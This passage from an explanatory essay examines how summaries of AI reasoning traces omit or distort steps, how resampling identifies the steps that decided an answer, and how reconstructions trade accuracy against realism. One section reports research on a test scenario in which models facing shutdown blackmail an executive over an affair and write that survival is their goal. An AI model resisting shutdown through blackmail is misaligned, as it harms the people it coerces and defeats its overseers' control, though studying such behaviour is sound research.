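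Published counts of how often summaries keep failed attempts are hard to find, even for open models, where anyone could do the counting. The closest substitute is a set of faithfulness ratings from *R3* (2025), which are favourable to summaries. GPT-4.1 mini, an older commercial model, condensed reasoning traces that were too long to use as training data, and people rated the results from 1 to 3 for faithfulness. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 3.0.

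But the top rating requires only that a summary capture "all core and necessary reasoning steps" without distorting them or leaving out crucial logic. Discarded attempts are neither core nor necessary to the result, so a summary could omit all of them and still score 3. The ratings suggest that a competent summarizer can preserve the main line of an argument, but they don't measure what happens to the rest.

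The instructions for a summary largely determine whether it includes failed attempts. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses several methods to convert traces into notes that models can consult on other problems. One prompt is for a list of at most seven steps and includes the instruction "Remove failed or irrelevant attempts." Under another, the model must extract the mistakes and misleading paths, explain why they are tempting, and not reproduce the full solution. The same trace could therefore yield one summary with no failures and another consisting almost entirely of them. Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the "key ideas", which would fit either kind, depending on whether a failed idea can count as key.

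A summarizer can also summarize a trace one attempt at a time. In *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026), the trace consists of marked "try" blocks, and a model condenses each block separately into its most important outcome, including any equation or number that matters. If every block gets its own line in the summary, a failed attempt should still leave some record.

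Length limits explain only part of what summaries leave out. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) tested summaries on a deliberately simple task, in which a model had to solve a list of 64 multiplication problems in order. After every 2,048 tokens, the model lost its trace and had to continue from the question, a summary of at most 128 tokens and the last 128 tokens it had written. The most useful information for the summary was which problems were already done. An untrained summarizer included this 51.8% of the time. After being trained on how well the model could continue from its summaries, it did so 90.0% of the time within the same limit. The untrained summarizer tended to write about the problem where the reasoning had stopped, much like the GPT-5.6 Sol summary that covered only the end of its trace.

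Some evidence suggests that records of failed attempts are worth keeping. In a Stanford student project, Shen had models alternate between summarizing their earlier attempts and trying the problem again. On two years of AIME problems, the best summarizing method preserved backtracking and raised accuracy by 11% over the first attempts. Commercial providers, however, produce summaries for users to read, and most users probably don't want a list of failed attempts.

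### Omission and distortion

A summary can leave something out (omission) or misstate what it includes (distortion). These failures affect a reconstruction in quite different ways.

In the earlier example of 16 equally likely traces for the vector problem, a summary that correctly names the strategy leaves four, including the true one. If the model used ratios but the summary names the cross product, four traces still remain, but the true one isn't among them. Any writer who trusts that summary will get the trace wrong, however capable the writer is.

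A reader who knows how often summaries are wrong can allow for it. If summaries name the wrong strategy one time in ten, a reader who sees "cross product" should give that strategy a probability of 90% and divide the other 10% among the remaining three, so that the true trace isn't ruled out when the summary is wrong. But outsiders don't know the error rate of commercial summaries, and they can't determine it from a comparison of 33 traces.

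Small words in a trace often express the model's doubts. Lee and colleagues compared models' comments on their earlier steps with whether those steps were correct. Steps with a positive comment were correct 78.1% of the time, steps with an uncertain one 66.2%, and steps with a negative one 45.6%. A summarizer that removes a question mark or an "I'm not sure" removes some evidence about where the errors are and makes the summary sound more confident than the trace.

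Even when a summary accurately mentions that a model revised a step, the original step may have been right. When models explicitly corrected an earlier step, the original was right 64% of the time, and the replacement was right 84% of the time.

Omission and distortion aren't always easy to separate. The summary of the rectangle problem contains nothing false, but because it leaves out a phrase, a reader may come away with a false belief about where the answer came from, as they might from a distortion. *R3*'s rating scale gives the lowest score, 1, both to summaries that omit key reasoning and to those that introduce incorrect logic, so the score alone doesn't show which happened.

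A researcher with visible traces could measure omission and distortion separately. To measure omission, they would list the discarded attempts and repaired errors in each trace and calculate the share that the summary mentions. To measure distortion, they would list the attempts and errors that the summary mentions and calculate the share that occurred in the trace. Suppose a trace on the vector problem contains a repaired sign error and an abandoned cross product, while its summary mentions the sign error and a failed comparison of coefficients that never took place. Both shares are one half. Lee and colleagues' "backtrack" and "attack" links could provide much of the list for each trace.

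By these measures, a summary like the one about the letter pairs does badly on omission if its trace contained any repaired errors, but it can't do badly on distortion because it reports no failures. The rectangle summary would pass both tests. To catch its fault, annotators would also have to compare each step's role in the trace with its role in the summary, and note where the summary presents a guess as a result or a check as a derivation.

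## Which steps decided the answer

Readers often most want to know what role a step played in the reasoning. For example, someone who asks why a model recommended against a loan wants to know which part of its reasoning decided the recommendation.

### What counts as a deciding step

A deciding step is one whose replacement would noticeably change the probabilities of the possible answers. The definition is counterfactual, because it compares what the model did with what it would have done if it had written something else at that point. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, make it precise with a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage. Let V be the probability that the model ends with a particular answer, given its trace up to just before the step. Let Q be the same probability once the step is in place. The advantage is

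A = Q − V.

They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that A is above 0.1 or below −0.1. The "particular answer" can be the correct one or the one the model gave. The model's answer is more useful for explaining a run, because a step that led to a mistake also decided the answer.

A step can also seem decisive because it is logically necessary. On the vector problem, the ratio route needs the first component of a − 3b, which is 10. But if the model would have calculated 10 whatever else it wrote, writing it down changes no probabilities. Du and colleagues give the example of a true-or-false expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. The model has to work out each part, yet each part has an advantage of zero.

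A step can also be prominent without deciding anything. A line such as "Therefore, k = −1/3" comes at the end, perhaps in a box, but the answer is usually settled by then. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cut traces off at increasing lengths and found that, past a certain point, the remaining steps had little effect on the final answer. A model may also name something as its reason when it would have done the same without it.

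### Cutting the trace and running it again

Researchers find deciding steps by resampling. They cut the trace just before a sentence and have the model continue from there many times, each time to a final answer. Then they do the same from just after the sentence and compare the two sets of answers. But a continuation without the sentence may still supply the same content, either immediately or later, which complicates the comparison.

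Suppose that on the vector problem the model has dropped a minus sign and written −8 for the first component of a − 3b. Its next sentence is "Wait, b starts with −3, so that should be 1 + 9 = 10." With this sentence in place, 95 of 100 continuations end in −1/3. Cutting just before it gives these (invented) results:

| What the continuation does | Continuations | Ending in −1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the sign immediately | 40 | 38 |
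| Corrects the sign later | 30 | 27 |
| Never corrects the sign | 30 | 3 |

The last three succeed by comparing coefficients instead. All the failures end in −7/3.

The sentence's measured effect depends on which continuations are included in the comparison. Over all 100, the model reached −1/3 in 68% of cases, which gives an effect of 27 percentage points. But 40 of those continuations began with much the same sentence. Without them, the model reached −1/3 in 30 out of 60 cases, and the effect is 45 points. Also leaving out the continuations that made the correction later gives 3 out of 30, and an effect of 85 points.

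All three figures are valid. The 27 points measure how much the sentence raised the model's chance of a correct answer at that point, while the 85 points measure how much the answer depended on the correction appearing at all. The largest figure needs the most caution, because continuations that never correct the sign may also differ in other ways, such as containing more errors throughout.

When there are more than two possible answers, a common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For the middle comparison, with −1/3 at 50% without the sentence and 95% with it, the divergence is

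0.5 log₂(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.05) ≈ 1.2 bits.

Du and colleagues object that this number doesn't show whether the sentence moved the model towards its answer or away from it, and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the number. They also point out that excluding similar sentences leaves very few continuations when the model nearly always writes the same thing.

Sampling error affects every version. If two probabilities are both near one half and each is estimated from 50 continuations, the estimated difference between them has a standard error of 10 percentage points, as large as the threshold that Du and colleagues use. They therefore search the whole series of estimates along a trace for lasting jumps between flat stretches, instead of testing each step separately.

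### Plans, second thoughts and calculations

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied resampling to an open 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations per sentence takes about 14,400 continuations for a trace of average length.

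When the sentences were sorted by function, those that set out a plan and those that expressed doubt or backtracked had the largest effects on the answer. Calculations made up about a third of all sentences but had smaller effects, presumably because they mostly follow from a plan the model has already made.

An older test gave a different ranking, with calculations mattering most. It interrupts the trace after each sentence and forces the model to answer immediately. This shows what the model could answer at that point, while resampling shows the answer it was likely to reach if it kept reasoning.

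One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by reasoning that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The chance of a correct final answer declined from sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Many sentences later it reached 419,430, which needs 19 binary digits, noticed the conflict with 20, and worked out why its first idea had failed. The forced-answer test missed sentence 13 because a plan to convert a number doesn't yet contain the answer.

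The model calculated 19 and checked the arithmetic before it explained the mistake about leading zeros in sentence 66. A reader might well pick that sentence as the moment of insight.

The ranking of sentence types is only suggestive because it comes from 20 traces and one main model. Bogdan and colleagues also say their analysis doesn't fully deal with cases where any one of several earlier steps would have been enough to produce a later sentence.

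### Whether a stated reason was the reason

Many of the same researchers went further in *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025). They argue that a single trace can't adequately support claims about causes, because it is only one sample from the many traces the model might have written. The same trace can contain both a sentence that steered the run and one that the model would have ignored.

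The main example is a well-known test scenario in which a model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional company. Alex reads that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe it at five o'clock and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. Their traces often contain sentences like "My primary goal is survival", which most readers would take as the motive.

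Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four open models, and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Their first measure of a sentence's importance excluded continuations that began with a similar sentence. Every kind of sentence scored about the same, and they attributed this to the models bringing back the deleted content later.

They therefore added a second procedure. After deleting a sentence, they search the new continuation for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match is close enough, they cut the trace again at that point and generate another continuation, repeating this until no close match appears. The number of rounds is the sentence's *resilience*. They then measure the deleted sentence's effect using only continuations that lack its content entirely, as in the comparison that gave 85 points on the vector problem.

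Statements about survival were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Removing them hardly changed what the models did. The divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, which for a choice between two options at even odds would be a shift of at most a few percentage points. Plans, such as a proposal to email Kyle about the affair, mattered more.

Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. Their caution is justified, because deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves the shutdown emails in the prompt, along with an instruction to consider what the situation implies for the model's ability to pursue its goals. The experiment shows that the models didn't need to write the sentence, but it is much weaker evidence about whether concern for survival played a part in their activations.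 Still, a summary that reported "the model decided to protect itself" would repeat a reason whose presence in the text made almost no difference, and a reconstruction would probably center on that reason.

### Edits by hand

One shortcut is to write a replacement sentence by hand and see its effect. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling, in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical question or suggested an alternative. They wrote some of these themselves and took others from other models' traces or from the same model in a different context. To resample, they let the model continue from the same point many times and kept a sentence that happened to have the intended meaning.

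The foreign sentences had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The model's own sentences had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The model could easily continue past a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while its own "However, that's speculative" addressed the idea it had just written. The two sets therefore differ in how well they fit the context as well as in their source.

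The difference was smaller in the text immediately after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan after 67.4% of its own sentences and 64.7% of the handwritten ones. On mathematics problems, the order was reversed, with 55.1% for its own sentences and 64.7% for the handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Handwritten edits may be good enough for mathematics, but someone who used them to test a model's decisions could wrongly conclude that its reasoning had no influence.

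### Following the probabilities through a trace

Resampling at regular intervals shows how the probability of every answer develops. Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) call the result an *answer-distribution trajectory*, in a paper titled *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*. For a trace of K tokens it is the sequence

p₀, p₁, …, p_K,

where p_k(a) is the probability that the model will end with answer a, given the first k tokens. They estimated it every 16 tokens with 16 continuations each time. A deciding step appears as a jump in the sequence.

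Two traces can reach the same answer in different ways. In one paper's example with two possible answers, the probability of the first answer stays at 0.9 throughout one trace, while in the other it starts at 0.1, rises to 0.4 and ends at 0.9. Only the second trace contains anything that changed the outcome. Measuring the model's uncertainty at each point doesn't always help find such changes, because entropy is the same whether the model is 90% sure of one answer or 90% sure of the other.

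The paper names several routes to a correct answer. In a *stable success*, the model favours the correct answer throughout. In a *rescue*, it favours a wrong answer at first and the correct one by the end. In a *detour*, it starts with the correct answer, shifts to a wrong one, and then returns. One of the failure patterns is the *escape*, in which the model initially favours the correct answer but moves away from it while reasoning. Across 16 open models and four sets of questions, models with similar accuracy could have quite different mixtures of these patterns.

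Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues also found that, for all seven of their measures, most of the variation was between traces by the same model on the same set of questions. They used only one trace per question, so this variation includes differences in question difficulty. It also includes sampling error, since an estimate from 16 continuations can have a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. Their traces were also short, limited to 600 tokens.

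Some traces have no deciding step. Du and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode off and on. The correct answer was already the likely outcome at the first step, and stayed so, in 24% of responses with reasoning off and 61% with it on. In those responses, the question had more or less determined the answer before the model wrote anything, which fits the traces from Claude Opus 4.8 that opened with the answer.

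In other cases the influence is spread over many slightly biased choices and can't be assigned to any one step. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and picked 40 traces in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They removed the hint from the question, kept the first part of the trace, and had the model continue. The longer the part they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

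### The same text with a different influence

Two models could write identical traces for the vector problem, including the dropped minus sign and the sentence that corrects it. If the first model almost always catches such slips eventually, its chance of reaching −1/3 was already 95% before it wrote the correction, so that sentence has an advantage of about zero. If the second model rarely catches them, its chance might have been 15% before the same sentence raised it to 95%, and the sentence decided the answer. Nobody could tell these cases apart by reading the traces.

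A step's influence therefore depends on what else the model might have written, so the trace alone does not determine it. Someone who has both the trace and the model can measure the influence by resampling. Someone who has only the trace must guess how the model usually behaves, and a customer who has only a summary must guess the trace as well.

The guesses can be badly wrong even within one trace. Du and colleagues show a geometry solution that twice raises the possibility of a mistake. The first time, the possible mistake is in the problem setup, and the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer doesn't change. The second time, it is in the coordinates of a particular point. The model finds a sign error, and the chance rises from about 52% to about 94%.

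Macar and colleagues found similar surprises when Qwen3-8B decided which job candidates to interview. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had a tiny effect, because the answer was already settled by then. A seemingly empty remark that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points for one résumé. Noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance by 5.9 points for another. "So maybe he's overqualified" was among the sentences that raised the chance most for four of the eight résumés, though only by about one point.

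*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises resampling on the grounds that it takes a lot of computation and is less "local", because it replaces the rest of the trace. The paper's own method, AttriCoT, measures how earlier parts of a trace contributed to the later text that the model actually wrote. By that standard, the 10 in the ratio route could count as an influence on −1/3 even if the model was certain to calculate it. This is closer to what people mean when they ask how a calculation works. But AttriCoT also relies on interventions, so a reader with only the text can't apply it.

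### Would a good summarizer pick out the key step?

A defender of summaries might reply that this makes little difference in practice, because a capable summarizer reads the whole trace, knows a lot about mathematics and how models reason, and will surely mention the step that mattered. The reply has some merit, since plans and changes of direction have larger effects on average and are also natural to include in a summary.

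Du and colleagues tested a closely related ability by asking language models with up to 32 billion parameters to act as judges and rate how much each step of a trace had changed the chance of reaching the trace's answer. Only about 2% of the steps were consequential. Because resampling is noisy, even a perfect judge couldn't score 100%. Du and colleagues therefore estimated the best achievable score by checking half of the continuations against the other half. The best judge scored about a ninth of that maximum on problems like those used to train other judges, and about a sixth on a separate set.

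Training helped the judges mostly when the model's answer was wrong. When trained judges picked the 0.5% of steps they considered most important, 55% to 60% of their choices were consequential if the answer was wrong, close to the ceiling of about 61%. If the answer was right, only 8% to 16% were, against a ceiling of 72%. Du and colleagues suspect that the judges did well on wrong answers partly because the small model often produced a wrong answer abruptly at the end, where it is easy to spot.

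Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, used a different definition and a stronger judge. They counted a step as important if the model could no longer reach the correct answer without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial model, distinguished important steps from removable ones with at most about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing on a balanced set. Removing steps in the order Gemini ranked them left longer sets of supposedly essential steps than removing them in random order, for all five models and both collections of problems.

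Simple classifiers that read the activations of the model doing the reasoning reached 80% or more. The labels came from a method that also uses the model's internals, which may have given these classifiers an advantage, although Nikankin and colleagues ran a control for this. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that similar classifiers can predict importance as measured by resampling, using a tiny fraction of the compute. A provider could therefore build a summarizer that flags the steps that decided the answer, using information unavailable to a summarizer that reads only the trace.

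These results count against the objection but don't refute it. Du and colleagues mostly studied traces from a very small model, and newer judges may be better. Neither team tested summaries, and a judge that can't rank steps might still mention the right one in a summary if it mentions many steps.

A direct test would start with an open model and questions that it answers correctly about half the time, since resampling reveals little when the model nearly always gets the same result. Researchers would use resampling to label the deciding steps before anyone wrote a summary. One summarizer would get ordinary instructions, and another would be required to include the step that most changed the model's chance of answering correctly. People who didn't know the labels would then match each summary to the steps of its trace.

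The researchers should measure how much more often the summaries mention deciding steps than other steps of the same type, length and position. Without that comparison, a summarizer that always reported plans would seem to have detected which steps influenced the answer. The researchers would also need the same kind of noise ceiling that Du and colleagues used, and separate results for right and wrong answers. They should also give the summaries to new readers and ask which step decided the answer, because a summary can mention the right step among six others without showing that it decided the answer. If those readers came close to the ceiling on correct answers, the defender of summaries would be right.

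## How a reconstruction selects one trace

Many traces may be compatible with a question, an answer and a summary, but a reconstruction contains only one. How the writer chooses that trace affects how often a reconstruction is right and whether a collection of reconstructions resembles a collection of real traces.

### The probabilities of the compatible traces

The *posterior distribution* is the probability of each compatible trace for someone who has seen the answer and the summary. With X for the question, Y for the answer and S for the summary, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a trace t as

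P(t | X,Y,S) = P(t | X) P(Y,S | X,t) / Σ P(t′ | X) P(Y,S | X,t′),

where the sum covers every possible trace t′.

In the earlier example of 16 equally likely traces, with summaries that mention half of the slips, four traces remain if a summary names ratios and mentions no slip. The two traces without a slip each have a probability of 1/3, and the two with a slip each have a probability of 1/6.

For real traces, nobody can compute the sum, because there are far too many of them. Nor can a language model simply write a trace from the posterior one token at a time. The probability of each next token would have to be proportional to

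P(token | X, text so far) × P(Y,S | X, text so far, token).

A language model ordinarily calculates the first factor. The second is the chance that a trace beginning this way will end with this particular answer and summary. Researchers looking for the steps that decide an answer estimate a similar chance by running the model many times from a single point. A writer would need the second factor for every candidate token at every position.

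One way to sample exactly from the posterior is to run the model repeatedly on the question and keep only the traces from runs whose answer and summary match the observed ones. On average, this takes 1/P(Y,S | X) runs per trace. If only the answer has to match, and the model gives that answer half the time, the average is two runs. If the summary also has to match word for word, and has an entropy of 380 bits (the low end of the earlier estimate), it would typically take about 10¹¹⁴ runs. A researcher would therefore have to accept a looser match, such as a summary that names the same strategy.

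This method also requires access to the traces. A customer who reruns a hosted model gets more answers and summaries but no traces, so they have to substitute a different model.

### Attempts to sample from it

Two papers from 2023 were among the first to treat written reasoning this way. Their goal was to train models on questions and answers that lacked worked steps, not to recover a hidden trace.

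Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) stored one trace for each question in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*. In every round, the model tried the question again without seeing the answer, and the new trace replaced the stored one if it reached the correct answer. With enough rounds and a model that changes slowly, the distribution of stored traces approaches the posterior over traces given the correct answer. Hard questions take longest, because a question that the model answers correctly one time in 50 gets a new trace once every 50 rounds on average.

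They also trained a second model, called a guide, to write traces when given the answer. Sometimes it learned to write nothing. With careful tuning it wrote full traces, but it reasoned almost exactly as the original model would have without the answer, then gave the correct answer whether or not it followed from the reasoning, so a check of the final answer would have passed these traces. In one run, the guide's text differed from the original model's by about 0.61 nats up to the final answer and by 42.5 nats from there on.

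Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, had more success with a model that is given both the question and the answer. They trained it with generative flow networks, which teach a model to write each text with a probability proportional to a score. Their score was the probability that an ordinary language model gives to the question, the trace and the answer in sequence. This score is easy to compute for any finished trace, and the method needs only the relative sizes of the scores, so it avoids the impossible sum over all traces.

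Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to produce high-scoring texts, but not to match their frequencies. Hu and colleagues show the difference by prompting a model for a random whole number up to 100. After reinforcement learning, the model gave valid numbers but still produced some much more often than others. Its numbers were almost perfectly uniform after training with a flow network.

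The paper's closest test to reconstruction used five-sentence stories with the fourth sentence missing. The model saw the other four, including the ending, and wrote the missing one. On BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, the paper's method scored 0.184 against the original sentences, compared with 0.094 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.081 for prompting. This is encouraging, but one sentence is much less to reconstruct than a 2,500-token trace, and the largest model in the paper had 6 billion parameters.

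More recent methods train on the visible traces of another model, called a surrogate. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace Inversion, by Zhang and colleagues, as one such method. If this training worked perfectly, the reconstructed trace would be a draw from the surrogate's posterior. It would be right about the hidden model only as far as the two models reason alike.

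Shen and colleagues use several surrogates and train on pairs of traces for the same question and response. One trace in each pair is what the surrogate really wrote, and the other is what a model wrote afterwards with the response in view. The training raises the probability of real traces relative to synthetic ones, which isn't the same as matching how often each kind of trace occurs. Suppose real traces have probabilities p(t) and synthetic ones q(t). With unlimited data and perfect training, the reconstruction model would give each trace a probability proportional to

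R₀(t) × (p(t)/q(t))^(1/β),

where R₀ is the model before training and β is a setting that Shen and colleagues fix at 0.1. The exponent is then 10, so a trace twice as likely to be real as synthetic would have its original weight multiplied by about 1,000. Actual training stops well short of this, but it pushes towards exaggerating whatever distinguishes real traces from synthetic ones.

### The likeliest trace, a random draw and another model's habits

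Even a writer who knew the exact posterior over traces would have to decide how to select one from it. Suppose that 30% of the traces compatible with a visible output contain a mistake that is later corrected, and that nothing in the output shows which ones.

If 30% of real traces contain a slip, a writer who wants to be right as often as possible should always write a trace without one, and will be right about this 70% of the time. But a thousand such reconstructions will contain no slips, while about 300 of the real traces will have one. Anyone who studied only the reconstructions would conclude that the model never makes this kind of mistake.

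A writer who draws from the posterior will include a slip 30% of the time, so the collection will have the true rate of slips. A reconstruction is right about the slip when both it and the original trace have one or neither does, which happens with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. But most of the slips will be in reconstructions of runs that had none, as with the rare misreading in run B.

The writer usually has a different model's habits. If that model would put a slip in 10% of traces, the writer is right 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 66% of the time. This beats a draw from the true posterior, even though the writer is badly wrong about the rate of slips. If the other model would put slips in 60% of traces, accuracy falls to 46%. A test that measures only the accuracy of reconstructions therefore gives higher scores to writers who leave out mistakes.

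The chance of getting every feature right falls quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose ten features like the slip are each present in 30% of the compatible traces, independently of one another. A writer who always leaves them out gets all ten right about 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰), while one who draws at random does so about 0.4% of the time (0.58¹⁰).

The trace with none of the ten features is still the most probable single trace, but 97% of real traces have at least one of them, and the average is three. The most probable trace is therefore unusually tidy. If a writer always chose it, each reconstruction would be the best single guess, but the set would be much tidier than the model's real traces.

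### Realism and accuracy

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proves a general result of this kind about restoring damaged images. It defines *distortion* as the average difference between a restored image and the original. It measures *perceptual quality* without reference to the originals, by how close the distribution of restored images is to the distribution of natural ones. The paper proves that allowing more distortion never increases the smallest distance between these distributions that a method can achieve, whichever measure of distortion is used. So among the best possible methods, a more realistic one is never more accurate, and is usually less accurate.

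Distance between distributions can sound abstract, but it has a practical meaning. Imagine a critic who sees one item and has to say whether it is real or restored, with even odds of each. The best possible critic is right with probability

1/2 + d/2,

where d is the total variation distance. For a single yes-or-no feature, d is just the difference between the two rates. The table applies this to the slip, assuming that the critic looks at nothing else.

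| Writer | Right about the slip | Reconstructions with a slip | Best critic is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves it out | 70% | 0% | 65% |
| Draws from another model's habits (10% slips) | 66% | 10% | 60% |
| Draws from the true posterior | 58% | 30% | 50% |
| Draws from another model's habits (60% slips) | 46% | 60% | 65% |

Each of the first three writers can become more realistic only by becoming less accurate. The last writer is less realistic and less accurate than the true posterior.

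Blau and Michaeli give an example that closely resembles the tidy trace. They took small images at random from 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blanks, added noise, and restored each one by choosing the most probable original. As the noise increased, more of the restored images came out blank. Only about one in 11 of the originals was blank, but the blanks were all identical while the digits varied, so the blank image was far more probable than any particular image of a digit.

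Most of this also applies to text, because the theorem doesn't depend on pixels. It requires an original, a degraded version that doesn't fully determine the original, a measure of difference and a distance between distributions. For reconstruction, the original could be the hidden trace, the degraded version could be the visible output, and the measure of difference could be a count of wrong features. The distance could be between the distributions of reconstructed and real traces.

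*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to translation, where the two goals are called accuracy and naturalness. The German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" indicates that the teacher is a woman. "My teacher is nice" loses this, and "My female teacher is nice" sounds odd. Reconstruction fits the theory more easily than translation does, because its goal is to recover an original text in the same language.

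Flamich and colleagues treat naturalness as a property of a system's whole output, not of a single sentence. The absence of slips is likewise a problem that can be seen only in a large collection of reconstructions, because a single reconstruction without a slip may be both perfectly natural and perfectly accurate. Flamich and colleagues also point out that a system could be perfectly natural but useless if it ignored its input and output random sentences from the target language.

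They also leave the choice of reference texts to the evaluator. The obvious reference for a reconstruction is a set of the hidden model's own traces, which outsiders don't have. A reader who finds a reconstruction realistic is probably comparing it with the traces of open models.

The trade-off between accuracy and realism varies by case. If half of the compatible traces contain a slip, always leaving it out and drawing a trace at random are both right half the time, so realism doesn't reduce accuracy. There is also no trade-off if the visible output reveals whether there was a slip. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes an extension that adds a third quantity, the number of bits available about the original. A more informative summary could therefore allow reconstructions that are both more accurate and more realistic.

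Blau and Michaeli prove that a draw from the posterior has at most twice the smallest achievable squared error, but this guarantee is less useful for traces. A similar limit holds for right-or-wrong scoring. If the most probable option has probability m, always choosing it is wrong with probability 1 − m, and a random draw is wrong with probability at most 1 − m², which is (1 + m)(1 − m) and so less than double. For one slip, the error rate rises from 30% to 42%. For ten features, it rises only from 97.2% to 99.6%, but the chance of a perfect reconstruction falls by 85%.

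### What seeing the answer does to the writing

Most people who want a reconstruction simply prompt a language model with the question and the answer and ask for the reasoning. The hope is that the model will write something like a draw from the posterior. An experiment by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, allows a fairly direct check. (They are a different team from the one behind *ReasoningFlow*.)

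In one experiment, a single model wrote reasoning traces for 935 mathematics problems under two conditions. In the first, it saw only the problem. In the second, it also saw the correct answer and was asked for reasoning that led to it. Traces that ended in a wrong answer were then discarded. The remaining traces from the first condition are samples from the model's own posterior given the correct answer, just as if the model had been rerun on each problem until its answer matched. If prompting with the answer worked perfectly, the remaining traces from the second condition would have the same distribution.

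The correct answer appeared in the first fifth of the trace in 26.6% of the traces written without access to the answer and 47.4% of those written with it, which were also shorter. Lee and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on the two sets and tested them on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Training on the traces written without the answer gave a score of 95.1%, compared with 78.9% for those written with it. Every trace in both sets had reached the correct answer, so checking answers could not have revealed the problem.

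Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured the influence of a visible answer in three ways, which they call kinds of anchoring:

- *Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the trace. It leaves out words that are already in the question and gives rare words more weight.
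- *Trajectory anchoring* is the average amount by which seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token of the trace.
- *Probabilistic anchoring* is the share of a model's surprise at the answer that disappears once it has read the trace.

For a trace of n tokens, trajectory anchoring is

(1/n) Σ [H(next token | X, text so far) − H(next token | X, Y, text so far)],

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction. A trace could avoid every word of the answer and still score highly, if the answer was steering the choice of each token.

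To stop the model from giving the answer away, Peng and colleagues told it not to reveal the answer until the end. They also tried a stronger version of this instruction that included threats. They compared both with a neutral prompt and with their own method, using 5,000 examples for each. The scores below are on a scale set by reference texts, including traces written without the answer at the low end and the answer itself, presented as a trace, at the high end.

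| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Stronger version | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to conceal the answer slightly reduced the overlap in wording, but it made the writing depend more on the answer at each step. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's finding that people told not to think of a white bear keep thinking of it, because they have to check whether they are thinking of it. A model told to avoid an answer may likewise have to keep track of it. The scores fit this explanation but don't test it, since none of them measures whether the model monitors for the answer.

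In their own method, the model first writes a skeleton of the reasoning. It labels each step with one of eight functions, such as planning, inference, evaluation or backtracking, and describes the step without values ("calculate the ratio", not "calculate 0.5"). It then writes the full trace from the skeleton. The model can see the answer throughout, but all three scores are 22% to 30% lower than with the neutral prompt.

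Models trained on the resulting traces also did better. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after training on traces from the neutral prompt, 56.3 with skeletons, and 59.5 when a model specially trained to use skeletons wrote the traces. But on AIME 2025, the same model's score fell from 70.0 before this training to 33.3 with the neutral traces and at most 44.2 with skeletons. Peng and colleagues attribute part of the drop to training data with little competition-level mathematics.

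In Lee and colleagues' results, seeing the answer did less harm than being asked for reasoning that leads to it, which is the most natural way to request a reconstruction. They kept the answer visible and changed only the instruction. When the prompt asked the model to derive the result before stating it, the trained copy scored 90.7%. With two more neutral instructions, it scored 93.7% and 94.3%, close to the 95.1% from traces written without the answer.

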